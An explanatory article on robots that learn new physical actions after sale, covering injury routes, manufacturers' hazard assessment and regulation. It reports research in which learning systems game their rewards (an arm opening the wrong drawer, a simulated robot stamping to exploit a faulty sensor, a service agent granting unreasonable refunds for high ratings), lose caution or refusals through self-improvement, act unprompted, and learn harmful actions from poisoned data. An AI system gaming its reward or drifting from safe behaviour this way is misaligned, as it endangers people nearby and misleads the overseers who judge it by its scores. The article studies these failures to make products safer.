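# Devices That Learn New Physical Actions After Sale: Safety Risks and How Manufacturers Manage Them

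## What it means for a device to learn new actions after sale

Some robots and other powered products can change how they move after a customer buys them. They do this through machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples or experience rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most products that use machine learning finish learning before they leave the manufacturer, but a few continue to learn from data that they, or other units of the same model, gather in use. *Learning after sale* is a lasting change in a device's behaviour that comes from such data. A *learned action* is a physical action that the device can perform because of that change, but could not or did not perform when its manufacturer assessed it.

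Before a product goes on sale, manufacturers look for hazards, which are possible sources of injury such as a moving arm or a hot surface. An action the device learns after sale may create a hazard they did not identify, and the first person to see it may be someone standing next to the machine.

### How engineers train a robot to move

A robot's policy is the part of its software that turns what the robot senses into movements. It takes in camera images and the current joint angles, usually with an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs target positions for the arm. According to Zhang and Deng (2026) in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, the policy in nearly all current systems outputs only positions, and a separate layer of motor controllers with fixed settings supplies the force to reach them. The policy has no information about that force, and the controllers cannot distinguish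 contact that the task requires from contact with an obstacle. If the hand meets something on the way, the controllers push harder as the gap between target and actual position grows, until something moves or breaks or a limit stops them.

A policy has parameters, sometimes billions of them, which are numbers that training adjusts. It has no line of code for an action such as "open the drawer", so engineers mostly have to run the policy and watch to find out what it will do.

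In its account of its own model, *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence divides training into showing, coaching and practice. Showing is imitation learning: a person repeatedly steers the robot through a task by remote control, and training moves the policy's output closer to what the person did. This easily gets a robot to succeed about half the time, but making it succeed every time is very hard because small mistakes compound. If the gripper lands slightly off, the scene no longer looks like anything in the training data, and the next mistake is bigger.

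Coaching deals with some of this. The robot works by itself until it goes wrong, then an expert takes over, and the correction is added to the training data. Practice is reinforcement learning, in which the robot makes many attempts and training makes the actions that led to good outcomes more likely. Identifying those actions is difficult because a mistake may not cause a failure until later. For example, a robot that picks up the filter holder of an espresso machine at a bad angle fails only when it tries to insert it. Physical Intelligence trains a second model to predict how well the task is going at each moment, and treats an action as good if the prediction rises after it. On espresso making, training on the robot's own experience more than doubled both the success rate and the number of drinks made per hour.

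The difference between showing and practice matters for safety. With imitation learning, a person has made the robot do something close to its new action at least once, while a robot trained by reinforcement learning may do something nobody has ever made it do, even approximately.

### Four ways a new movement can appear

Suppose a company has sold 10,000 wheeled robots, each with one arm, for use in people's homes. It assessed the robot for picking up objects, with the hand moving at up to 0.25 metres per second. The tasks, places, users, speeds and forces that such an assessment covers are the robot's *assessed limits*. After the sale, the robots start opening and closing kitchen drawers, and each one uses a drawer 20 times a day. That makes 200,000 uses a day in total, so a fault that occurs once in a million uses would turn up about every five days.

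Four different things could lie behind the drawers, and people often run them together.

**A locked model in a new situation.** A device may do something new even though its model has not changed. A locked model's parameters stay fixed until the manufacturer replaces them, but the model may already have been able to pull a handle before anyone put it in front of a drawer. In September 2026, the company Figure tested fixed models in unfamiliar settings by renting 30 homes around San Francisco and having humanoid robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels in them. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report, Figure used a single fixed version of its Helix 2.5 model for each task, adjusted nothing for the new homes, and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure. The robots completed the whole task in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's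 *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Physical Intelligence distinguished coping with new settings from learning new skills in 2025, when it tested an earlier model in unfamiliar homes; only the first was its goal. In such cases, nobody sees the particular movement in advance, but the manufacturer had the model in its laboratory before the sale and could have tested it on a drawer.

In-context learning is a related case. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, defines it as adapting a model while it runs, through demonstrations, examples or instructions. For example, an owner explains that her drawer sticks, and the robot then handles the drawer correctly without any change to its parameters. If the robot no longer has the explanation the next day, the change is lost. If it stores the explanation and uses it again the next week, the change lasts and counts as learning after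 sale.

In **an ordinary software update**, engineers decide that the robot should handle drawers, collect demonstrations, train a new version and send it out. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* describes adding dishwasher loading with no new algorithms, "just new data". The people who chose the skill can test the finished version in the laboratory before any customer's robot performs it, though there is no new code for a reviewer to read.

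In fleet learning, many units send recordings of their work to the manufacturer, which trains a new model on the pooled data and sends it back to all of them. Because every version passes through the manufacturer, it can have a person check each one before release, but it may choose not to. Research systems may lack this check. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sent 16 robots a new version after every 50 training steps. People could take over a robot mid-task, but the published procedure includes no review between versions. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which used up to 96 robots, operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. Staff were therefore present to see new behaviour as the robots performed it, which would not be the case in a kitchen.

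In **on-device learning**, a single unit changes its own behaviour from its own experience. For example, a robot tugs at a sticky drawer, detects that the drawer opened, and pulls a little harder from the start next time. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes the same cycle of trying an action, observing the outcome and adjusting. Unless the manufacturer has built in an approval step, nobody sees the change before the robot acts on it. After a year, a fleet of 10,000 robots could have 10,000 slightly different policies, with no copy of any of them at the manufacturer.

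Researchers draw the boundary in somewhat different places. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) count an update as "self-evolution" only if it comes from experience, lasts, and involves some mechanism by which the robot itself explores, reflects or reconfigures. The last condition is less useful for judging a product's safety, since a robot that has learned to close a drawer closes it with the same force whoever started the update. In their account, an update can change the robot's policy, its perception, its store of skills, the way it breaks a job into steps, or its software model of its own body. All of these stay fixed while the robot is moving, over milliseconds to seconds, and are updated in a slower cycle of hours to months. The slower cycle leaves room for human review, in which a responsible person checks a learned change before devices act on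 it.

Most robots have no such cycle yet. Engineers train them, freeze what they have learned and ship them, and Nguyen and colleagues note that most existing robots discard much of the experience they gather. In November 2026, Zhang and Deng wrote that a typical robot's "learning stopped the day it was deployed" and that no learning loop yet runs without a human. But the humans in the loops above mostly keep the learning going by labelling attempts and putting objects back, so their involvement doesn't mean that anyone has checked whether the result is safe.

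Research is still moving away from robots whose abilities are fixed at sale, and some companies' plans depend on that change. In July, 钟 (2026) reported in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that the robot maker 1X intended to start selling its NEO humanoid in the United States in 2026 for about $20,000. Remote human operators would handle tasks the software could not, and data from customers' homes would make the robot more autonomous over time.

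### How product safety normally works

For an ordinary appliance the work runs in a settled order:

1. The manufacturer lists the hazards, given who will use the product and for what.
2. It reduces them. It changes the design where it can, adds guards or automatic stops, and warns users about what is left.
3. It tests a sample, or pays a laboratory to do so.
4. It declares that the product meets the rules or, for some products, obtains a certificate from an independent body.
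5. It builds copies of the sample and sells them.

In March 2021 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) held a forum on products that use machine learning. Deborah Prince of UL, a standards and testing organisation, listed the elements of a traditional safety standard in her slides (CPSC, 2021). They are construction, protection against injury, performance, production tests, marking and instructions, all of which suit a product whose design is finished.

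The procedure assumes that the unit in a customer's home keeps behaving like the unit in the laboratory. Parts wear, but engineers can foresee how, and a laboratory can test a hinge by opening and shutting it tens of thousands of times. Software updates make the assumption less reliable. Swathi Young of Integrity Management Services, another speaker at the forum, ended her steps for validating AI products with renewal of the certificate, either on updates or after a period of time. This works when updates arrive occasionally as separate versions. A robot that adjusts itself every night has no obvious moment for renewal, and the same difficulty applies to the EU's rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour".

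Mahmood Tabaddor, also of UL, listed the lack of a worst case for standards testing among his practical concerns. A tester can load a fixed arm with the heaviest object it accepts, run it at full speed and be fairly confident that daily use will be milder. If the arm keeps learning, she doesn't know what the worst case will be next year. Tabaddor also extended the usual formula for risk, severity multiplied by probability. For AI products, he wrote risk as a function of scale (the number of products, how connected they are, or both) and of the rate at which they learn. The drawer robot shows why scale matters, since a bad habit in a fleet update reaches 10,000 kitchens instead of the one affected when a single unit learns it by itself.

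UL 4600, UL's standard for autonomous products, partly addresses devices that keep learning after sale. Manufacturers following it prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe in defined conditions and over its whole life. Under a note in the standard, they should also continually revalidate functions that keep updating from experience, and review the safety case after a "sufficiently large change". Prince's excerpt gives no figure for how large that change must be.

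Dave Wilson of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry body, was less worried. Wilson argued that a product designed to be safe under human control is likely to be safe under artificial intelligence as well. He gave the example of a gas burner with a thermopile, a part that turns the heat of the pilot flame into a voltage. Without the flame there is no voltage, and the gas valve stays shut whatever the thermostat does. This is a good argument where the built-in protection covers the hazard. A speed cap of 0.25 metres per second, if it sits outside the policy, will still apply whatever the robot learns. But if nobody designed the robot with drawers in mind, the cap does little to protect someone whose fingers are in a drawer when the robot pushes it shut at 0.2 metres per second.

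### What the CPSC's staff asked in 2021

CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (May 2021) lists staff concerns that include system failures, dangerous interactions between product, user and surroundings, and the possibility that a product might evolve as it adapts to data and over-the-air updates. The staff saw this last problem clearly, though the document is now dated. The forum's speakers at the time illustrated consumer AI with smart thermostats, toy dolls and robot vacuum cleaners. The document gives the staff's view rather than the agency's official position, and every page carries a notice that the Commission had neither reviewed nor accepted it.

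They proposed to put four questions to any product:

1. Does it have AI or machine-learning components?
2. What are their functional features?
3. How do they affect consumers?
4. "When AI/ML learns is the next iteration still safe and reliable?"

For the fourth, investigators would have to find out whether the technology transforms the product or its use over time, and to what extent. The staff wanted to measure that transformation against parameters set in advance.

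Before selling the drawer robot, a manufacturer can answer the first three questions for the version it will sell. The robot will pick up objects, and it might bump someone or drop a glass. Each new version raises the fourth question again and may change the answers to the second and third. With fleet learning, the manufacturer can hold back the next version and examine it, but with on-device learning, each robot produces its own new version at home, perhaps overnight. Parameters set in advance would help in both cases, but someone has to choose them before knowing what the robot will learn, and a list written for picking up objects might well contain nothing about drawers.

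Gil Alterovitz of the National Artificial Intelligence Institute described to the forum a simulated game of hide and seek by the AI company OpenAI. The software players started with ordinary play but developed unusual strategies as they kept learning, until the seekers could never find the hiders. Alterovitz used the example to argue that unusual situations can arise when no one monitors regularly. It does not show a risk of injury, because nobody can get hurt in a simulation.

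The agency's staff thought they could act without a new law. No statute directed the agency to regulate AI as such, but its authority over consumer products already covered those containing AI. However, the staff expected to have too few people with software and machine-learning expertise. They also expected investigations to be difficult, because it is hard to replicate an incident consistently when the product keeps changing. If a drawer robot hurts someone on Monday and learns again on Tuesday night, an investigator who arrives on Friday will be testing a different policy unless someone has kept a copy of the old one.

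## How a learned action can injure someone

A change in the drawer robot's policy can cause an injury only if it produces a movement that is forceful enough, or happens in a bad enough place, to do damage. The movement injures someone only if they are within reach and nothing else, such as a force limit or their own reflexes, prevents the harm in time. Learning can lead to an injury by eight routes, each with a different warning sign for the manufacturer.

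The evidence comes from robot arms in laboratories, simulations and software agents, not from injury reports. In most of the robot experiments, engineers further trained an existing policy in a laboratory, whereas a product would learn while people used it at home. The training methods are similar enough to make the results relevant to products, but the percentages below are not injury rates.

### Actions outside the assessed limits

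A learned action can injure someone most directly when a robot uses a useful new ability in a room, or near a person, that the risk assessment did not cover. For example, a robot trained on recordings from kitchens may learn to pull handles. In a bedroom, it may then pull the handle of a tall chest of drawers that nobody has fixed to the wall, and the chest could tip over onto someone.

Learning a harmless task can also make a robot better at a hazardous one. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movements but differ in what they mean. In one pair, the robot puts a plug-like object into a harmless slot or a power socket. They took vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and trained them further on only the safe task in each pair. In simulation, as the models got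 better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones.

The results were similar on a real arm, which completed 46.0% of the safe versions and 39.6% of the hazardous ones across five kinds of task, with 100 trials for each condition. In the task of handing something to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, it completed 89 safe handovers and 82 hazardous ones. Adding examples of refusal to the training data cut the hazardous average to 0.4% and left the safe average about the same. In simulation, though, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs that looked or sounded alike, so the policies may have learned what a forbidden scene looks like without learning why it is dangerous.

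A robot can also act when nobody has asked it to. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six robot policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, where the possible tasks included opening a drawer and turning on the stove. All six started moving in every one of 200 episodes, and five completed a task nobody had requested in between 30.5% and 94.0% of episodes. The likely cause is that every training example shows a robot doing something, and some teams delete the moments when it stands still, so the policies have no examples of waiting. Adding a line that told the robot to stay still unless it had a task did not stop any of the six.

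The experiment used fixed models, so it didn't test how learning changes the problem. But a home robot will sometimes mistake part of a conversation for an instruction, and each new skill adds another action it might then start.

New surroundings can also make a familiar task dangerous. In real-arm tests for *VLA-Stem* (2026), researchers tuned a policy on 50 demonstrations per task, then put obstacles in the way. The arm collided with them in 73% to 100% of trials, depending on the task and on whether the obstacles moved. Adding a safety layer reduced the collision rate to between 20% and 40%, which is still too high for a kitchen. The obstacles in these tests were objects, but *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, notes that such systems often have no way to detect a person who appears unexpectedly.

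This route to injury is the easiest to notice if the robot records what it does, because the manufacturer can compare each task, room and object in the logs with the list it assessed. For example, if a robot sold for picking up objects logs a steady pull on something that does not lift, it is operating outside the limits the manufacturer assessed.

### Trial and error near people

Reinforcement learning involves failed attempts because the robot learns by varying its movements, and some variations go badly. A failed attempt in a laboratory might break a cup, but a robot in a home could injure someone by shoving a sticky drawer harder while their hand is resting on the edge.

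A device that learns by trial and error can make a very large number of bad attempts. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes a simulated task in which straying onto grass counted as unsafe. A standard trial-and-error method spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best performance. The study's alternative methods had no unsafe steps during training because they practised entirely inside a learned simulator. A physical robot would need far fewer attempts if it started from a competent policy, so the figure illustrates the risk of trial and error but does not predict how many unsafe attempts a kitchen robot would make.

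Early practice is risky even with a competent starting policy. The second model, which estimates how well an attempt is going, has been trained only on the old behaviour and can give meaningless values for anything new. According to *FORCE* (2026), a study of trial-and-error training on real robots, such values can cause dangerous, erratic motions. Its method adjusts the estimates before letting the policy change much. A manufacturer would still be tempted to allow practice because of the improvement in performance. In the study, copying human demonstrations had opened a drawer in only 35% of attempts. With practice, average success over six tasks rose from 45.0% to 98.3%, and the average number of steps per attempt fell from 112.8 to 38.9.

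A robot that completes a movement in fewer steps gives a person nearby less time to see what it is doing and get out of the way. The study treats fewer steps as a mark of better movement, which is fair for a robot working alone, and much of the reduction may come from less fumbling.

If a robot pulls the same drawer with a different force or from a different angle each time, that is a warning sign that it is exploring, which means trying different actions to learn which ones work. A manufacturer that believes it has switched exploration off in customers' homes should see little variation in force or angle.

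### Rewards that leave out care

Training strengthens whatever actions raise the reward, the score each attempt receives. If a robot learning to shut a drawer is scored only on whether the drawer ends up shut and how quickly, a hard push scores as well as a gentle one, or better. The robot gradually learns to push hard because the score doesn't penalize force.

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared rewards for training a simulated arm to take a small object from a person's palm. They treated 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag, as the limit for safe contact. When the reward covered only reaching the hand, the arm exceeded the limit in 52% of runs. Adding a term for contact force cut that to 13%, with no loss of speed. The full reward, which also discouraged jerky movements and a fast final approach, cut it to 0.2%.

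This is encouraging, but 0.2% of the drawer fleet's 200,000 daily uses would still be 400 a day. Raising the penalty isn't a simple fix, because it can stop the robot from doing its task. Doubling the weight on force made the arm overly cautious, and when *Trajectory First* (2025) greatly raised the penalty for collisions in a simulated button-pressing task, the robot learned not to touch the button at all. An update team whose robot stops working has an obvious reason to lower the penalty again.

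A faulty reward can also increase one kind of failure even as the success rate rises. People can't label every attempt in 10,000 homes, so developers increasingly use a learned model to score attempts from video. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used one called Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the arm opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they trained the same policy on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

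They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training:

| Training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Scored by Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Scored by true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Scored by corrected Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A simple rule explains the result. When training also penalises straying too far from the old policy, the best new policy gives each outcome a share proportional to

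old share × exp(score / β),

where β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its old behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of attempts get nowhere and score 0.1, while 15% open the right drawer and 15% the wrong one, both scoring 0.6. With β at 0.5, right and wrong openings both grow to about 27%. They grow together because both look much better than getting nowhere. If the scoring model gave the wrong drawer 0.1 as well, wrong openings would fall to about 12% and right ones would rise to about 32%.

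The usual checks miss this problem. A developer would check whether the scoring model can distinguish successes from failures and whether the success rate rises during training. Here, a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time because most failed attempts made no progress. When only wrong-drawer failures were counted, the figure was 54%, barely above chance. The corrected version in the table scored each attempt again on video frames re-rendered to show every object not named in the instruction in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer earned no credit.

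A manufacturer could catch both problems by tracking peak contact force, closing speed, and the number of objects the device moved without being asked to, alongside the success rate. None of these should rise as the success rate rises.

Bad training data, whether someone recorded it by mistake or planted it on purpose, can teach a device a harmful action even when the reward is sound. DeGeurin (2026) reported a demonstration of this in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. Signs of bad data may include recordings of unknown origin or a movement that appears only in one unusual situation.

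### Forgetting a protective behaviour

A policy's skills share the same parameters. Training on drawers changes those parameters, and the robot can lose an older behaviour if the new data contains no examples of it. Engineers call this forgetting. It is most dangerous when the lost behaviour protects people but is rarely needed. Suppose the drawer robot originally paused whenever a small child came close. After training on a month of recordings made mostly in homes without children, it no longer pauses, and no one discovers this until a child comes near it.

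Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on real robot arms in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* They taught a policy five single-arm tasks in sequence and scored each task from 0 to 100 by how many of its steps the robot completed. Policies trained on one task each averaged 86.9. The policy trained in sequence averaged 31.4 after the fifth task, and scored 20 and 0 on the first two tasks. The result was similar for five two-armed tasks, with an average of 38.3.

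Mixing old demonstrations into the new training, a method called replay, raised both averages to 97.2. Keeping 2% of the old demonstrations was enough to prevent any average loss, as long as the training used them often. When only 5% of training batches came from old demonstrations, scores on earlier tasks still fell by about 21 points on average.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports largely similar results. In its simulations, large policies with broad earlier training forgot almost nothing when about a fifth of the old data was kept in training, and much less than small policies when only 2% was kept. Without any old data they forgot heavily, and their success rate on one set of tasks fell by around 70 percentage points. A little retraining quickly restored the lost skills, so the policies still held the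 knowledge in some form. Retraining can help once an engineer notices the loss, but it doesn't protect people near the robot before then.

Both studies measured skill at tasks, but neither tested whether a robot still stops for a child. There is reason to expect replay to preserve that behaviour less well, because a small random sample of old recordings can miss rare events. Suppose the manufacturer has 5,000 old recordings, ten of which show the robot pausing for a child, and keeps a random 2%. The chance that it keeps none of the ten is about 82%. To keep them reliably, the manufacturer would have to select them deliberately, which requires knowing which behaviours are protective. Nguyen and colleagues found in their survey that existing self-improving systems have no explicit mechanism that prevents an update from removing a safety-critical ability.

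If an update leaves a robot less likely to pause when it should, a dashboard might at first show the change as an improvement, because the robot pauses less often and finishes sooner. To detect the problem, the manufacturer has to compare how often the robot paused with how often it should have. Repeating the old safety tests on the new version would reveal the problem before release.

### Losing caution through experience: two studies of software agents

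A device can also become less cautious without any change to its parameters. The evidence comes from the two studies below of software agents, which are programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks. Neither study involved a physical machine.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls harmful drift in self-improving agents "misevolution". The study covers changes that such an agent makes to its model, its memory, its tools, and the way it organises its work. In the model tests, language models trained themselves on tasks they had generated, and all of them scored worse on safety afterwards. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps. An agent that operates a computer had avoided phishing websites but stopped avoiding them after it trained itself.

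A coding agent solved ordinary programming problems for three rounds and stored summaries of the strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before this and 54.4% when given the summaries. Adding a note that told it to treat these memories as reference material raised refusals to 66.9%.

In a separate simulation of customer service, the researchers tested an agent every ten rounds for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. Reorganising the work of another agent system to improve its coding performance cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from 36.3% to 5.6%. Agents that built their own tools and later reused them did so unsafely in 65.5%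 of test cases on average.

In those experiments, something in the experience itself may have been bad, as the refund plainly was. In April 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ruled out that explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* by letting agents learn only from harmless tasks. They used seven language models, kept each model's parameters fixed, and stored the experience in an external memory. In one setting, a simulated household, the agents gathered experience from 269 harmless tasks and then faced 269 hazardous instructions, such as pouring water on an alarm clock and turning it on.

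All seven became less safe. In the household tests, the share of hazardous instructions they carried out rose by 3.3 to 11.9 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, it rose from 21.2% to 29.0%. Supplying more memories at a time reduced safety further, even though each memory was harmless. In a run of more than 800 steps on web tasks, the unsafe rate never returned to its starting level.

The researchers replaced the memories with padding of equal length to test whether any extra text in the instructions might distract a model. In this round of tests, GPT-4o's rate was 27.9% with memories and 23.4% with padding, against 21.2% at the start. For DeepSeek-V3.2, padding made no difference. So most of the effect came from the content of the memories, which gave advice on how to get things done and almost none on when to leave something alone.

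However, part of the increase came from agents becoming more capable, not less cautious. The researchers reviewed the household cases in which an agent had switched from a safe response to an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, the memory mainly helped by correcting the format of the plan. The agent had been "safe" only because it had failed at the task. Like the robot arms that got better at safe and hazardous tasks together, these agents gained ability without getting better at judging when to use it.

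How far these findings apply to a home robot depends on how it is built. Many robots have a language model that breaks a request into steps and a separate policy that moves the arm. If the language model keeps notes from one day to the next, it works much like the agents in these studies and could plausibly drift in the same way. Locking the model would not prevent this, since the models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment were locked. As in the refund example, a customer might praise the robot once for clearing up quickly, and the robot might store the lesson that quick is good.

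Neither the percentages nor the measure carries over to robots. Refusing a written request is a different behaviour from stopping when the arm touches someone. A robot that could never refuse requests cannot lose that ability, and new memories do not affect a speed cap outside the policy. In the April study, including refusals among the stored experiences limited the damage, but the agents then began to refuse harmless requests too.

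The sudden collapse at round 60 is a problem for the manufacturer because monthly tests that would catch a slow decline might miss a single bad lesson. To find such a lesson, the manufacturer could check new memory entries for general rules with words like "always" or "faster", and test the planner with the same few dangerous requests after each batch of entries.

### A body that has changed

A robot needs a model of its own body, including its arm length, gripper weight and joint resistance, to move accurately. The model is correct when the robot is sold but becomes less accurate as joints wear, sensors drift and owners attach things. Nguyen and colleagues list such changes among the main reasons for letting robots learn after sale, but found that current safeguards largely overlook updates to the body model.

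A learned action can become dangerous in two ways when the robot's body changes. First, the robot may not detect the change, so its hand is not where the software calculates it to be. For example, if an owner puts a thick rubber cover on the gripper, the robot closes a drawer without accounting for the two centimetres the cover adds to its hand. Second, the robot may adapt to a worn part, which makes the repair dangerous. If a joint stiffens over a year, the robot gradually learns to push harder. When a technician replaces the joint, the robot still uses the extra force and slams the next drawer.

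No experiment described here measured either of these in a home robot. The closest is a simulation in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), based on a sensor failure known from legged robots. Rough movement overloads the motion sensor, which then reports a higher speed than the robot's actual speed, so a robot rewarded for speed earns more reward by stamping. The simulation includes this effect by design, so it shows what a robot could learn from a faulty sensor, but not how often that would happen.

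A manufacturer can get an unusually clear warning of physical changes in the robot by having it move its empty arm through the same exercise every night and record the effort each joint needs. If the effort changes slowly, parts are wearing. If it changes overnight, somebody has repaired or damaged the robot, or put clothing on it, and what it learned about pushing is out of date.

### Safe skills in an unsafe order

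Actions that are harmless separately can injure someone when a robot combines them, so a manufacturer that tests each skill alone could miss the danger. *RoboSafe* (2025) includes a test case that combines putting a fork into a microwave with turning the microwave on, though it is harmless to do the first alone or to turn on an empty microwave. It reports that agents often fail to put the steps of long tasks in a safe order. The drawer robot could likewise open a low drawer or carry a pan of hot water across the kitchen safely, but if it opens the drawer and then carries the pan, someone who steps back could be hurt.

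These hazards are hard to find because the mistake can occur many steps before the injury. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes how a reasonable reading of a request can lead to an unsafe plan, and how a valid plan can still produce an unsafe movement. Making one layer of the software safer does not make the whole robot safe. The number of skill combinations also grows much faster than the number of skills. A robot with 10 skills has 90 ordered pairs of different skills, and learning an eleventh skill adds 20 more pairs to consider.

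An emergency stop can itself cause an injury. *ARGOS* (2026), which uses a language model to search for hazards, gives the example of a robot delivering hot soup while a child is playing. When the child darts in front of it, the robot correctly makes an emergency stop, but the soup keeps moving and could burn the child.

Trained refusals have a similar weakness. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robot policies that had been trained not to perform a certain task. Some never turned on the stove when they started the task themselves, but turned it on every time they took over halfway from another policy. Others left a forbidden task unfinished by dropping the bottle they were holding, which a test that only checks task completion would count as a successful refusal. The paper's own method trains a policy to hold still from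 any point in the task. Across the main tests, that policy finished the forbidden task in 1.3% of takeovers and dropped nothing, but the tests only used tasks where holding still was safe. It may not be safe with a drawer, because a robot that freezes while pressing one shut on someone's fingers keeps them trapped.

Manufacturers should check the logs for chains of skills that never occurred in testing and for skills that start from an unfamiliar position, such as with a drawer already half open.

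### People who rely on old habits

People also learn how a device behaves and come to rely on it. After a few months, the drawer robot's owner knows that it waits until she has taken her hand away before it closes the drawer, so she stops checking. Then an update makes it wait only one second. The new behaviour might be acceptable in a kitchen where nobody had seen the old one, but she still has her hand in the drawer because she expects the robot to wait.

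Jang and colleagues similarly argue that robots that start without an instruction are dangerous because they move and touch things when a person has good reason to expect them to keep still. None of the experiments in this section measured how people's habits respond to a changed robot, so the size of the risk is unknown. It probably depends on the kind of learning. A fleet update changes every robot on a known date, so the manufacturer can at least tell people. With on-device learning, there is no set date to announce, and two robots that look identical can behave differently. A visitor who owns the same model may wrongly expect the robot to behave like his own.

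Customers will often call to report this problem themselves, saying that the robot used to behave differently. Other signs are that people press the stop button more often after an update, or that their hands are more often in the robot's path just before it moves.

### A hazard list for the drawer robot

A manufacturer's original assessment of a robot that picks up objects might list three hazards: the arm bumps into someone, the robot drops something, and the gripper pinches a finger. If the robot then learns to open and close drawers, the manufacturer will get a longer list by going through each route to injury and asking who could be nearby and what the robot leaves behind.

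| Hazard | How the learned action could cause injury | In the original assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Arm bumps into someone | The robot reaches for a handle at the height of a toddler's head | Partly: reaching for objects, but not for handles |
| Trapped fingers | It pushes the drawer shut on a hand, because its reward counts closed drawers or it has forgotten to pause | Partly: the gripper, but not the gap behind the drawer front |
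| Fingers held in place | It detects contact, stops, and keeps pressing | No |
| Knives within reach | It opens the wrong drawer, or leaves the right one open, and a child reaches in | No |
| Tipping furniture | It pulls on a free-standing chest, or opens several drawers so that the weight shifts forward | No |
| Child climbing | Open lower drawers make a staircase to the worktop, and the child's weight can tip a loose unit | No |
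| Child imitating | A child who has watched the robot slams a drawer while a sibling's hand is in it | No |
| Open drawer in the way | Someone carrying a hot pan walks into it | No |

In the last five rows, the robot can injure someone without touching them. It may be in another room when the injury happens, so neither a touch sensor nor a speed limit would help. A manufacturer that assesses only what the moving arm can hit will miss all five.

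Most of the entries can be remedied in the same general way, by having the robot deal with the hazard as part of the task. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a set of tests for robot planning, separates goals that are unsafe in themselves, such as cutting a battery with a knife, from goals that become safe once the robot deals with a hazard, such as moving a power strip before it waters a plant. Closing a drawer is a goal of the second kind, because it is safe if the robot first makes sure the gap is empty. Opening one is safe if the robot knows what is inside, knows that no child is near, and shuts it afterwards. But each of these conditions requires another behaviour that the robot has to have and could later forget.

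The manufacturer also needs to reassess the hazards it has already listed. It assessed dropped objects with a drinking glass in mind, but a robot that can open drawers can also pick up what is inside them, and could drop a knife.

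## When a learned change outruns the safety certificate

Suppose that before the first sale, the manufacturer of the drawer robot properly assessed it for picking up objects, tested a sample and signed a declaration that the robot met the rules. Two years later, 10,000 robots are opening and closing drawers, but the file supporting that declaration doesn't mention drawers.

Conformity assessment is how a manufacturer shows that a product meets legal safety requirements. It treats a tested sample as evidence about every other unit. An update sent to every robot makes the old sample out of date, but the manufacturer can test a new one. With on-device learning, testing one robot no longer shows how the others behave. Suppose one robot in 100 has learned to slam drawers. If the manufacturer tests ten robots at random, there is a 90% chance that none of them slams drawers. It would have to test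 about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

It is also hard to know when to test. Suppose a robot learns to pull half a percent harder each night. No single night's change would worry an engineer, but after a year the robot would pull about six times as hard if nothing else limited it. An alarm that compares each night's force with the previous night's would never go off, so the manufacturer has to compare the robot with the version it originally assessed.

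The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) cited these problems before the EU rewrote its rules for machines. Its reasons for the change include the effect of software updates on a machine's behaviour after sale, and doubts about whether manufacturers can fully assess machine learning before sale.

### What the EU will require of machines that learn

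*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, describe machines that work on defined tasks but "can learn to perform new actions".

The Machinery Regulation may not cover the drawer robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, and the recitals give washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. The regulation doesn't define a household appliance. A robot vacuum cleaner is surely one, but a wheeled robot with an arm that does whatever its owner asks is harder to classify. If it is an appliance, the manufacturer has to follow the radio equipment rules and the EU's General Product Safety Regulation. The latter includes a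 product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the things to consider when judging its safety, but has nothing as specific as the rules below. The exclusion would not apply if the company sold the same robot to hotels. The rest of this discussion assumes that the Machinery Regulation covers the robot.

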